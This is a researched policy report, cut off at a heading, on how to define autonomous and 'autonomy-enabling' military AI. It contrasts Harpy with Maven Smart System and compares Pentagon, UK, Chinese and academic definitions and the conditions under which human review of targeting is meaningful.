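# Defining Autonomous and Autonomy-Enabling Military AI: When Human Review Is Unlikely to Be Meaningful

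## What military autonomy and human review mean

Military autonomy is the ability of weapons, other military equipment or software to perform a task in war without a person directing it. Human review is a person's check of a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Both matter most when an armed force decides what or whom to attack, and two systems now in use handle that decision in opposite ways.

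Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds something to strike. Its seeker homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a sales brochure from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies, attacks and destroys radars. It can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which compares such weapons to airborne mines. People decide whether and where to launch a Harpy, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits. The manufacturer's description is weak evidence of autonomy because, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points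 out, contractors tend to use whatever terms win contracts. But that article also judges Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition, and dates the capability to the early 1990s.

Maven Smart System is a software platform, not a weapon, that Palantir supplies to the US Department of Defense. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works in a strike. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. A user picks one, compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same interface. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Sandboxx's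 *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, told reporters that people always make the final decision to engage.

So one machine needs no approval for each attack and the other does, but sources differ on how much that approval is worth. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that officers "supposedly" review every target, and quotes a Chatham House researcher's concern that approval could become a mere formality. CSIS is more favourable, saying that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. Neither gives figures for how long officers spent on each target or how often they refused one, which a reader would need to choose between the two accounts. Anyone writing a definition has to decide whether to cover only machines like Harpy or also software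 whose human approvals may mean little.

### The kill chain

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists six steps for targets that emerge at short notice. The table shows these steps alongside the two systems.

| Step | Work in the step | Harpy | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target | The munition searches for radar emissions | Models flag objects in video and other data |
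| Fix | Staff confirm what it is and where | The munition identifies the radar | Software combines sources on one map; analysts validate the labels |
| Track | Sensors keep hold of the target | The munition stays on the signal | Live feeds show the object to the user |
| Target | Staff check legal and other restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval | Any human check comes before launch and covers a type of target in an area | Software ranks targets and strike assets; a person approves |
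| Engage | The order goes to a weapon's operator, who attacks | The munition dives on the radar | A person orders the strike; a separate weapon carries it out |
| Assess | Staff compare the result with the aim | Others must look, since the munition is gone | Software reviews damage reports and produces new target lists |

Machines can take over work in every row. Finding, fixing and tracking are mostly perception, while the "target" step mixes arithmetic with judgement. Matching fuel and range to a location is arithmetic, but checking the law of war and the no-strike list requires judgement about a particular place and the people in it. Software is already used for both kinds of work. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* gives examples of programs that propose targets and programs that calculate expected collateral damage. Wood, Robbins and colleagues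 (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish decision support that processes intelligence from decision support that nominates targets. The second kind narrows the choice before the officer sees it.

Air Force planners note that the "target" step can be the longest of the six, and that staff can save time by working on it alongside the others. They also accept that targeting may have to be finished within minutes. When the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, they expect the last steps before the strike to proceed without lengthy coordination and approval. Pressure to shorten human review therefore predates current software and comes partly from doctrine.

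### In, on and out of the loop

A person's place in this chain is usually described in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. Just Security roughly equates in-the-loop systems with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and on-the-loop systems with its "operator-supervised" ones. US policy requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Contrary to a common belief, it does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

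Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" can mislead because people use them both for what a machine can do and for what its owners let it do. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which puts that person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on its engineering and partly on its users' choices. If so, a change of orders can change a system's label without any change to its hardware.

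A weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A drone may steer itself and still wait for a person to choose its target. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their own flight paths after losing the radio link and prioritise targets with onboard vision. Calling such a drone simply "autonomous" or "not autonomous" hides which of these tasks the machine did. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum across sensing, identifying, engaging and movement, and finds no universally accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon.

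The loop metaphor is also limited because it describes a person's position but not what the person can do there. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) argue in *Beyond Killer Robots* that someone formally in the loop must also be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome.

### What a person must judge before an attack

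International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, supplies the content of that judgement. Distinction obliges an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the practical measures that give effect to these two principles, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, goes through them one by one. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

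- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm;
- refrain from an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive.

An attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and must choose the objective least dangerous to civilians when several offer a similar advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though Quéguiner argues that the duty to verify was already law before the protocol.

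Quéguiner reads verification as a duty to use the best means reasonably available and, when in doubt, to get more information before attacking. This doesn't require certainty, but a bombing raid on mere suspicion breaks the rule. When a target appears suddenly, staff may run a faster analysis using criteria they set beforehand, but the procedure must still leave room for practical precautions. Quéguiner cites reports from Iraq in 2003 that collateral-damage assessment usually worked well for pre-planned targets but badly for emerging ones, which left no time to do it properly.

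States have not settled who has to make these judgements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. According to its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, machines may carry out technical tasks, but the law binds the people who use them. Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that a machine might one day perform it as well as a human or better. This disagreement has limited bearing on human review, because once an armed force offers a person's approval as its safeguard, that person has to be capable of making the judgements.

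Suppose a program recommends a building as an enemy command post and an officer must approve the strike. The officer's review must be able to catch a wrong recommendation and stop it. To verify the target, the officer needs evidence about the building besides the program's own label. To judge proportionality, the officer needs to know who is likely to be in and around the building and what the strike would gain. The officer also needs the skill to interpret the evidence and enough time to ask for another look if in doubt. To fulfil the duty to cancel, the officer needs the authority to refuse and a way to halt the attack.

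A reviewer with enough time can still lack the evidence needed to catch a mistake. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a base, had long since become a school. It is unclear whether AI played a part, and officials blamed human error. But a reviewer with only those maps could not have found the mistake, however long the review lasted.

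Human review can take place before the final command to attack. Air Force staff normally begin planning deliberate strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead, so officers can examine a fixed site days before anyone attacks it. A thousand strikes in a day is therefore a reason to ask when the review took place, but it does not by itself prove that there was none. Quéguiner adds that the attacker must update the information if time passes between the decision and the attack.

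### Working definitions

In this report, meaningful human review is a check by a person who has the time, information, competence and authority to detect a wrong recommendation and stop it. All four are required, so a review by an expert who has plenty of time but no authority to reject the recommendation is not meaningful.

An autonomy-enabling system keeps a formal human decision but makes meaningful review structurally improbable. "Structurally improbable" means that review is unlikely in normal planned use because of design, tempo, staffing or opacity, rather than one operator's carelessness. Tempo is the number of decisions a system requires per hour and the time a person has for each. Opacity is the degree to which a reviewer cannot see or test the grounds for an output. If an officer has half an hour and a full file for each target but approves without opening the file, the failure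 is personal. It is structural if the planned roster allows only a few seconds per target, or if the screen shows a score with no evidence, because replacing the officer would not fix either problem.

Neither expression is a settled legal term, but the concern behind them is common. The ICRC warns that a user who launches an attack solely on a program's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". It links this risk partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* raises the possibility that such software could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The working definition adds that the cause lies in how a force builds, staffs and runs the system.

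The label therefore applies to a system in a particular use. The same software could be ordinary decision support in a headquarters that examines three nominations a day and autonomy-enabling in one that approves hundreds. "Improbable" is also a matter of degree, and no treaty sets a threshold.

One objection is that the definition is too broad, since commanders have always relied on files they could not check, and Quéguiner accepts that the law does not require personal knowledge of every target. This objection has some force, and not all reliance on software should be treated as a defect. Still, a commander can question the analyst who compiled a file, and that analyst can be held responsible for bad intelligence. Software can never be held responsible, and a commander can question it only if its developers build in a way to do so, which is why the ICRC wants interfaces that let users challenge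 an output.

### What hangs on the classification

In the United States, whether a weapon is labeled autonomous affects who must approve it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's 2023 update of its autonomy directive came with a new working group to support senior-level reviews. Whether a weapon needs this review can depend on small distinctions. Under the update, operator-supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles do not need it as long as they target equipment and not people, according to the news site Breaking Defense.

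Prohibitions also depend on how a system is classified, although most are still proposals. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026) reports that governments have agreed no binding rules after 13 years of UN talks. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people, a demand it repeated in December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). For decision-support systems, it mostly asks for testing, legal review and limits on use. A system reclassified from autonomous weapon to decision support may therefore escape a ban and face only these conditions. Systems can also move the other way. In September 2026, the expert group at the Geneva talks described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "combination" of weapons and technological components. EJIL: Talk!'s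 *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests that this wording could bring networked sensors and analysis software under the mandatory legal review of new weapons.

Contracts can also depend on what these words mean. The AI company Anthropic restricted the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand to drop that restriction and another on mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk". Claude had been supplying Maven's language-model functions, and CSIS cites reporting that US forces used it through Maven in the Iran war. On its face, a limit on "fully autonomous" weapons does not cover a program in which a person gives the order to strike, however poor that person's review is.

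Responsibility after a bad strike is harder to trace. Quéguiner finds a level of liability at each link in the chain of decision, from the intelligence service that supplied the data to the commander who relied on it. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks and an unlawful strike follows, it is unclear whether or how the commander would be held responsible.

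## Choosing a definition that fits its purpose

Anyone defining an autonomous weapon should first decide what the definition is for. It might go into a treaty that bans a class of weapons, a procedure that sends some weapons to senior officials for approval, a supplier's contract, or a technical standard for testing. The wording can differ between these uses because mistakes have different consequences in each. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers systems the rule shouldn't apply to, and under-inclusive when it misses systems the rule should apply to. An over-inclusive ban could outlaw air defences that navies depend on, and governments would refuse to sign it. An over-inclusive approval procedure gives officials some extra cases to review. A ministry can therefore use a broader definition for approvals than it would accept in a ban. A contract needs wording that the supplier can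 apply without seeing classified plans, and a standard needs criteria that engineers can measure.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defend this kind of pragmatism. A geneticist may define a yellow Labrador by its genes and a hunter may define it as a dog that fetches shot birds, and neither is wrong. Weapons are artefacts that keep changing, so when accuracy and usefulness conflict, they lean towards usefulness. They still set six requirements for a "base definition", the general one from which drafters start:

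- accuracy, as far as possible;
- usefulness in many settings;
- acceptability to scientists and to everyone else who has to work with it;
- neutrality of judgement, so that the wording does not decide in advance whether the weapons are lawful or wise;
- neutrality about time, so that nobody has written it to ensure that such weapons do, or do not yet, exist;
- neutrality about use, so that it does not tie the technology to one role, such as killing people or defending ships.

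A neutral definition is useful even to someone who wants a ban. If it only describes the weapons and a separate article prohibits them, opponents can accept the definition and argue about the prohibition. In practice, though, negotiators often design categories around the rule they have in mind. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that in 2021 the chair of the Geneva talks took up a French–German idea and suggested separating fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones.

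### The broad definition and three test cases

Three weapons make useful test cases. The first is an anti-personnel landmine that explodes when someone steps on it. The second is an interceptor battery that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them by fixed rules while a crew watches. The third is a hypothetical drone that hunts for enemy soldiers on its own and keeps adjusting its target-recognition model during the mission.

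The US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all use roughly the same definition: a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard view", and on their reading it covers all three test cases. In a passage quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the ICRC explained that a broad definition has the advantage of covering weapons already in service, which lets people examine what makes some of them acceptable. But it would be hard to write one rule for everything the definition covers. A ban strict enough to prohibit the drone would probably prohibit the interceptor too, although the interceptor shoots at objects with nobody aboard.

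Lundgren and Wood also object that the standard view, read literally, includes combat dogs and the bats that American researchers planned to fit with incendiary devices in the Second World War. It could even include a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and posts messages to them. These examples are a minor problem, since most readers would not count a dog or a chatbot as a "weapon system". Lundgren and Wood's objection to the word "can" matters more in practice. A drone with a failed sensor cannot select a target, so on a strict reading a regulation on autonomous weapons would not apply to it until someone repaired it.

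In 2017, Norway narrowed the category without referring to machine intelligence. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, who collected 12 official definitions, Norway excluded highly automatic weapons already in use because they operate within tight limits of space and time. That reasoning covers interceptors, but it is harder to apply to landmines, which can remain active for decades.

### Demanding more of the machine

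Other drafters narrow the category by requiring more advanced technical capabilities. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual, distinguished automated from autonomous systems. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

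None of the three test cases clearly meets this standard. That may be the right result for the landmine and the interceptor, but the learning drone fits neither of the ministry's categories. It changes its own behaviour, so predefined rules do not predict its output, but few people would say it understands a commander's intent. Taddeo and Blanchard warn that such systems end up in a grey area, or that officials wrongly classify them as automatic.

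In the same manual, the ministry stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and would not develop any, and that none yet existed. Because its definition set such a high standard for full autonomy, this promise did not require the ministry to give anything up. Watts told Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the standard might be unattainable and was out of line with many other states' definitions. The campaign group Article 36 acknowledged at the time, in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, that the ministry knew about this mismatch.

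The British approach has some merit because it keeps the word "autonomous" for machines that would raise new moral questions. The manual also sensibly told officers to check what manufacturers meant by the term. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that rules about future machines may help regulators anticipate the technology. But there is no agreed test for "understanding". Software agents built on language models can now take a general instruction and plan their own steps, and two officials could disagree in good faith about whether such an agent understands what its user wants. The ministry has since withdrawn the manual, and Lundgren and Wood find its replacement less strict, though still narrower than the standard view.

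Taddeo and Blanchard base their own definition on computer science instead of "understanding". They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change its "transition rules". Its users deploy it to exert kinetic (physical) force, and it can identify, select or attack a target by itself. An internal state is the machine's configuration at a given moment, and a transition rule determines how the machine moves from one state to the next. An interceptor that goes from searching to tracking has changed its state. The learning drone also changes its rules. A landmine does neither because it only reacts to pressure, and Taddeo and Blanchard class it as automatic.

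This classifies the test cases more sensibly than the British wording does, but the interceptor is harder to classify than it looks. Taddeo and Blanchard count rule-based systems as autonomous if they can change state by themselves. A very simple battery that fires whenever a radar signal crosses a threshold is hard to distinguish from a mine with a better sensor. An examiner would have to inspect the software to settle the matter, and a foreign government is unlikely to allow that.

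Lundgren and Wood's main objection is that this definition is not neutral. They argue that a weapon that rewrites its own programming cannot pass the testing that international law requires, so the definition makes autonomous weapons illegal before any debate begins. But the definition says only that a weapon "may" be able to change its transition rules, so a system with fixed rules still qualifies. Taddeo and Blanchard make this easy to misread, however, by insisting elsewhere in the article that adaptability belongs in the definition. Lundgren and Wood also object to the word "agent", which for lawyers implies someone who can bear responsibility. Taddeo and Blanchard use it in a technical sense, but readers of a treaty might take it in the legal one.

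The reference to the purpose of deployment is a more serious weakness. Lundgren and Wood point out that, under Taddeo and Blanchard's wording, an armed autonomous drone sent up only to look for the enemy is not an autonomous weapon for that flight, even though a commander could switch it to attack halfway through. Read literally, the "or" in "identify, select or attack" also makes the definition too broad, because it includes a weapon that identifies targets and then waits for a person to choose and attack one.

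Taddeo and Blanchard are right to treat human control as a way of operating an autonomous weapon, not as the opposite of autonomy. Many official definitions miss this point. Under their definition, a manufacturer cannot stop a weapon from counting as autonomous just by adding a human supervisor.

### China's narrow category for a ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) starts from the purpose. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. The basic characteristics of an unacceptable system include, but are not limited to:

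- a payload sufficient to kill;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to terminate the operation once it has started;
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learning from the environment in a way that expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

China suggested banning systems that meet all five conditions, modelled on the existing protocol against blinding laser weapons. A typical landmine meets the first four but would not be banned because it does not learn. The learning drone would not be banned if its operator can recall it, or if it makes some attempt to tell soldiers from civilians. Very few weapons would meet all five, and any that did would already break the rule of distinction, so the ban would add little to existing law.

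The paper also leaves a gap between its two categories. Its acceptable systems must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that nobody can recall fails this condition, but if it does not learn, it falls outside the proposed ban.

China's case for a narrow definition is partly diplomatic. In its paper, China says that the technology has both civilian and military uses, and predicts that a wider discussion would increase disagreement and make any outcome harder to reach. It adds that autonomy at some links of the kill chain need not cause indiscriminate harm, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. This is a fair argument for starting small, and the requirement of constant human control over acceptable systems is demanding. But the narrowness looks like a choice, because Taddeo and Blanchard cite a 2011 definition from the Chinese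 military that covered any weapon using AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, and mentioned decision-support components.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, Canada questioned the stress on lethality because it thought this could lead to non-lethal autonomous weapons. SIPRI avoids the word because lethality depends on how people use a weapon and what effects follow, not on its design. China's *Working paper* (2025) supports further talks in Geneva but neither repeats nor withdraws the five characteristics.

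### A category for weapons that use AI

Thresholds like China's exclude most weapons now in service, and Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, consider that a reason to reject them. They propose a category called AI-LAWS, for AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems. A system belongs to it if it meets two criteria:

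- it needs machine learning or other AI methods to function, and these bring risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets or getting worse after deployment;
- at least one capability that depends on those methods contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, "with or without human oversight".

This category includes the learning drone but not the landmine or the rule-based interceptor. It also excludes Harpy, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard its simple radar tracking as predictable. They worry about failures that fixed rules do not produce. For example, a model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its operators may not notice. The category covers systems that advise people as well as systems that act, so their examples include Maven and the Israeli military targeting system Lavender. Most definitions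 of autonomous weapons leave out both.

Wood and colleagues would object to any category based on AI. They compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology, and want regulators to name particular systems and uses. A vision model that labels vehicles and a language model that relays orders have different faults, so one rule is unlikely to suit both. The second criterion partly meets this objection because it names a use.

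The reference to AI-specific risks is harder to defend. An official would have to know a system's risks to decide whether it needs the scrutiny that would reveal them. The official could assume that every learned model carries such risks, but then the category becomes very large. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to use the category to trigger extra oversight and testing, and its size is tolerable for that purpose, but it would be unworkable as the scope of a ban.

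Applied to the three test cases, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Landmine | Rule-based interceptor | Learning drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Covered, as Lundgren and Wood read it | Covered | Covered |
| UK, 2017 | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Not covered | Covered if it can change state by itself | Covered |
| China's unacceptable systems | Not covered, since it does not learn | Not covered, since its crew can stop it | Covered only if it meets all the other conditions |
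| AI-LAWS | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

### Building a definition from parts

Lundgren and Wood conclude that drafters should assemble the definition they need from modules instead of looking for a single one. They start by defining autonomous systems in general as machine-based systems that, if they work properly, can identify and carry out processes towards a goal set by a person, with no human input at the time. Adding weapons gives the base definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a machine-based weapon that, if it works properly and once someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets with no human input at the time. The term "machine-based" excludes dogs, and the condition about working properly means that a broken drone still counts.

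Drafters then add terms for the level of autonomy, the autonomous functions, lethality and the class of target. Other modules cover movement, swarming, explosive force, and electronic, cyber and information warfare.

Suppose a government wants to ban weapons that seek out and attack people and change their own targeting rules in the field. Lundgren and Wood think weapons that learn during use would probably be illegal even without a ban, but are worth banning in advance. The drafter could proceed as follows.

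1. Start with the base definition. It covers the interceptor and the drone, and also the landmine if a pressure plate counts as identifying a target.
2. Name the functions: finding, selecting and engaging targets. This makes clear that a drone which only steers itself is outside the ban, as is a missile that follows a target chosen by a person.
3. Add the target class. The words "designed to target people" remove the interceptor.
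4. Consider lethality, and leave it out. Including it would release weapons built to injure. A drafter who does need the term should write "designed to be lethal", because even a household hammer can kill.
5. Add learning. The words "able to change its own rules for selecting targets while in use" remove the landmine and leave the drone.

The resulting definition covers machine-based weapon systems that are designed to target people, can find, select and engage them after activation with no human input at the time, and can change their own rules for selecting targets while in use. The condition about proper functioning still applies.

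This wording does what the government asked, but it leaves a large gap. It would not cover a drone whose recognition model was trained and frozen before launch, although that drone picks out people just as independently as one that keeps learning. A government that objects to machines choosing human targets, as the ICRC does, should drop the learning term and exclude landmines by name. One advantage of the modular method is that a drafter can see which term excluded the drone.

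Lundgren and Wood's method leaves some of the hardest work to drafters. Their template includes the phrase "autonomy of level n", but there is no agreed scale, so each drafter has to explain what n means. A government could also choose modules that exclude its own weapons, much as Britain did with a single threshold. Lundgren and Wood want the interested parties to draft definitions together and be open about their political aims. That may work in a standards committee, but it is a lot to expect of treaty negotiators.

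### Whether modules can capture tempo and opacity

None of these modules covers tempo or opacity. Lundgren and Wood do not claim that their list is complete, so a drafter could add both. But the base definition of an autonomous weapon requires that there be no human input at the time, which excludes Maven because a person approves each strike. Adding tempo and opacity would not change this, since extra conditions can only narrow a definition.

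The drafter can instead start from the base definition of autonomous systems, which covers software that detects and ranks possible targets by itself, even if a person approves the result. The drafter can then add a function, nominating targets for a person's approval, and terms for opacity and tempo. The opacity term might specify that the display does not show the reviewer the evidence behind a nomination. The tempo term might specify that planned staffing leaves the reviewer less than a stated time for each nomination. The AI-LAWS criteria cover the same software more directly, but they have no such terms, so they do not distinguish careful uses from rushed ones. They also exclude software that uses fixed rules and no AI, even if it overwhelms its reviewers.

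An inspector can check for opacity partly by examining the software and the screen. Tempo also depends on staffing, so doubling the number of reviewers could change a system's classification even if the software stayed the same. Lundgren and Wood dislike definitions under which a weapon's category changes with its momentary use, and a definition that includes tempo is open to a similar objection. But a planned roster changes less often than the purpose of a single flight, and Wood and colleagues accept that context and limits on use usually matter more than the system itself to whether a use is permissible. Tempo therefore fits better in a rule for approving deployments than in one for approving equipment.

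The working definition of an autonomy-enabling system is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of neutral judgement, because a manufacturer or an armed force would dispute that meaningful review is unlikely. A drafter can reduce the problem by including only measurable facts in the definition, such as the number of nominations per hour, the time available for each and the evidence on the screen. Testing can then show whether those facts make meaningful review unlikely.

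## Testing whether a weapon selects and engages targets itself

Nearly every official definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the weapon can select and engage targets without a person. Anyone applying that test has to decide what counts as selecting a target, how precisely a person must choose a target for the choice to count as human, and whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by what it has been ordered to do. Two official texts address these questions in some detail. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons determines which American weapons need approval from senior officials. A paragraph that a UN expert group adopted in Geneva in September 2026 describes the weapons that a future agreement might cover.

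### The Pentagon's categories

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, or by around September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline or what it changed. This section discusses the 2023 wording, and an official should check for a newer version before relying on it.

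The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not their force is lethal. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (for example by laser or wire), cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Anti-personnel landmines fit the standard definition on Lundgren and Wood's reading, but the Pentagon excluded them through this list of exceptions without changing the definition.

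Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because of the word "further", a weapon is still autonomous if an operator chooses the area, the hour and the type of target before launch and the weapon then selects and engages targets itself. The Pentagon defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". An operator who tells a weapon to attack enemy radars has not selected a target in this sense, because "enemy radars" is neither an individual target nor a specific group.

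The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a working paper for the Geneva talks, gave an earlier version of the definition that referred to a "human operator". The 2023 text drops "human", but Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, which rules out software as the operator.

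An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It needs no approval to attack. One example is a missile-defence battery that fires by itself while a crew watches. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, would also qualify if its crew can halt it in time. According to Sari, it searches, evaluates threats, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. Such weapons are autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even with someone watching, because a person who can only veto an attack has not selected the target.

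A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It can still find and identify possible targets on its own, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target in the final approach. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, are an example. Just Security reports that an operator flew the munition and gave up control only for the final dive, when it could keep following the selected target even if the data link failed.

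The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. With these, the operator's choice is less closely tied to what the missile hits. The operator selects a tank, the missile flies towards it, and the seeker then switches on and locks on to whatever it recognises. The Pentagon accepts this as human selection if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view at that moment, but it sets no minimum probability. On a crowded battlefield, the best available tactics might still leave a fair chance of hitting a different tank.

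A "specific target group" is a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The directive excludes general classes of targets and types, such as one model of tank, so the operator must identify particular tanks. The weapon can then choose among the targets within the group. An operator who selects a formation of ten tanks need not decide which drone hits which tank, or which tanks to leave if there are only six drones. Just Security criticizes the Pentagon for not explaining how tightly bound such a group must be. The glossary sets no maximum size, no maximum distance between members and no time limit on a selection.

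### Where "can" meets "intended"

The directive's two main definitions overlap. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that its users *intend* to send only against targets a person has selected. A weapon that can select targets by itself, but whose users have decided not to let it, fits both definitions.

US officials have usually resolved this overlap by looking at how the weapon is used. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States gave the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. If an operator identifies a particular tank and fires the missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead fires it to loiter over an area and find a tank on its own, it could count as autonomous.

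The approval rules follow the same reasoning. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. This includes weapons with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. The exemptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, not people, to defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack;
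- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The military could try to avoid review by buying a weapon as semi-autonomous and switching on its search mode later. The directive partly closes this loophole. Acquisition rules must require staff to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, and commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way without specific approval. But an ability that nobody intends to use does not trigger a review, so the senior officials may not examine it until someone wants to use it, perhaps during a war. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

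The directive sets out a procedure for approving offensive fully autonomous weapons and does not ban them. Because it does not show whether any have been approved, it does not establish Just Security's reading that the US military currently authorises none.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive also requires that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", so this requirement does not distinguish between the two categories. A fully autonomous weapon can meet it if a commander who understands the weapon exercises judgment in deciding where, when and against what to launch it.

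According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon's operating environment. This is reasonable for weapons as different as a naval gun and a drone swarm, but it also leaves officials with no fixed standard for deciding when to reject a weapon.

Other clauses are more useful because an official can test them. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. Before development, the reviewing officials must verify that the design allows appropriate judgement, and before fielding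 they must verify that the interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it. None of these clauses sets a minimum decision time or a minimum amount of evidence that the operator must see.

### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report

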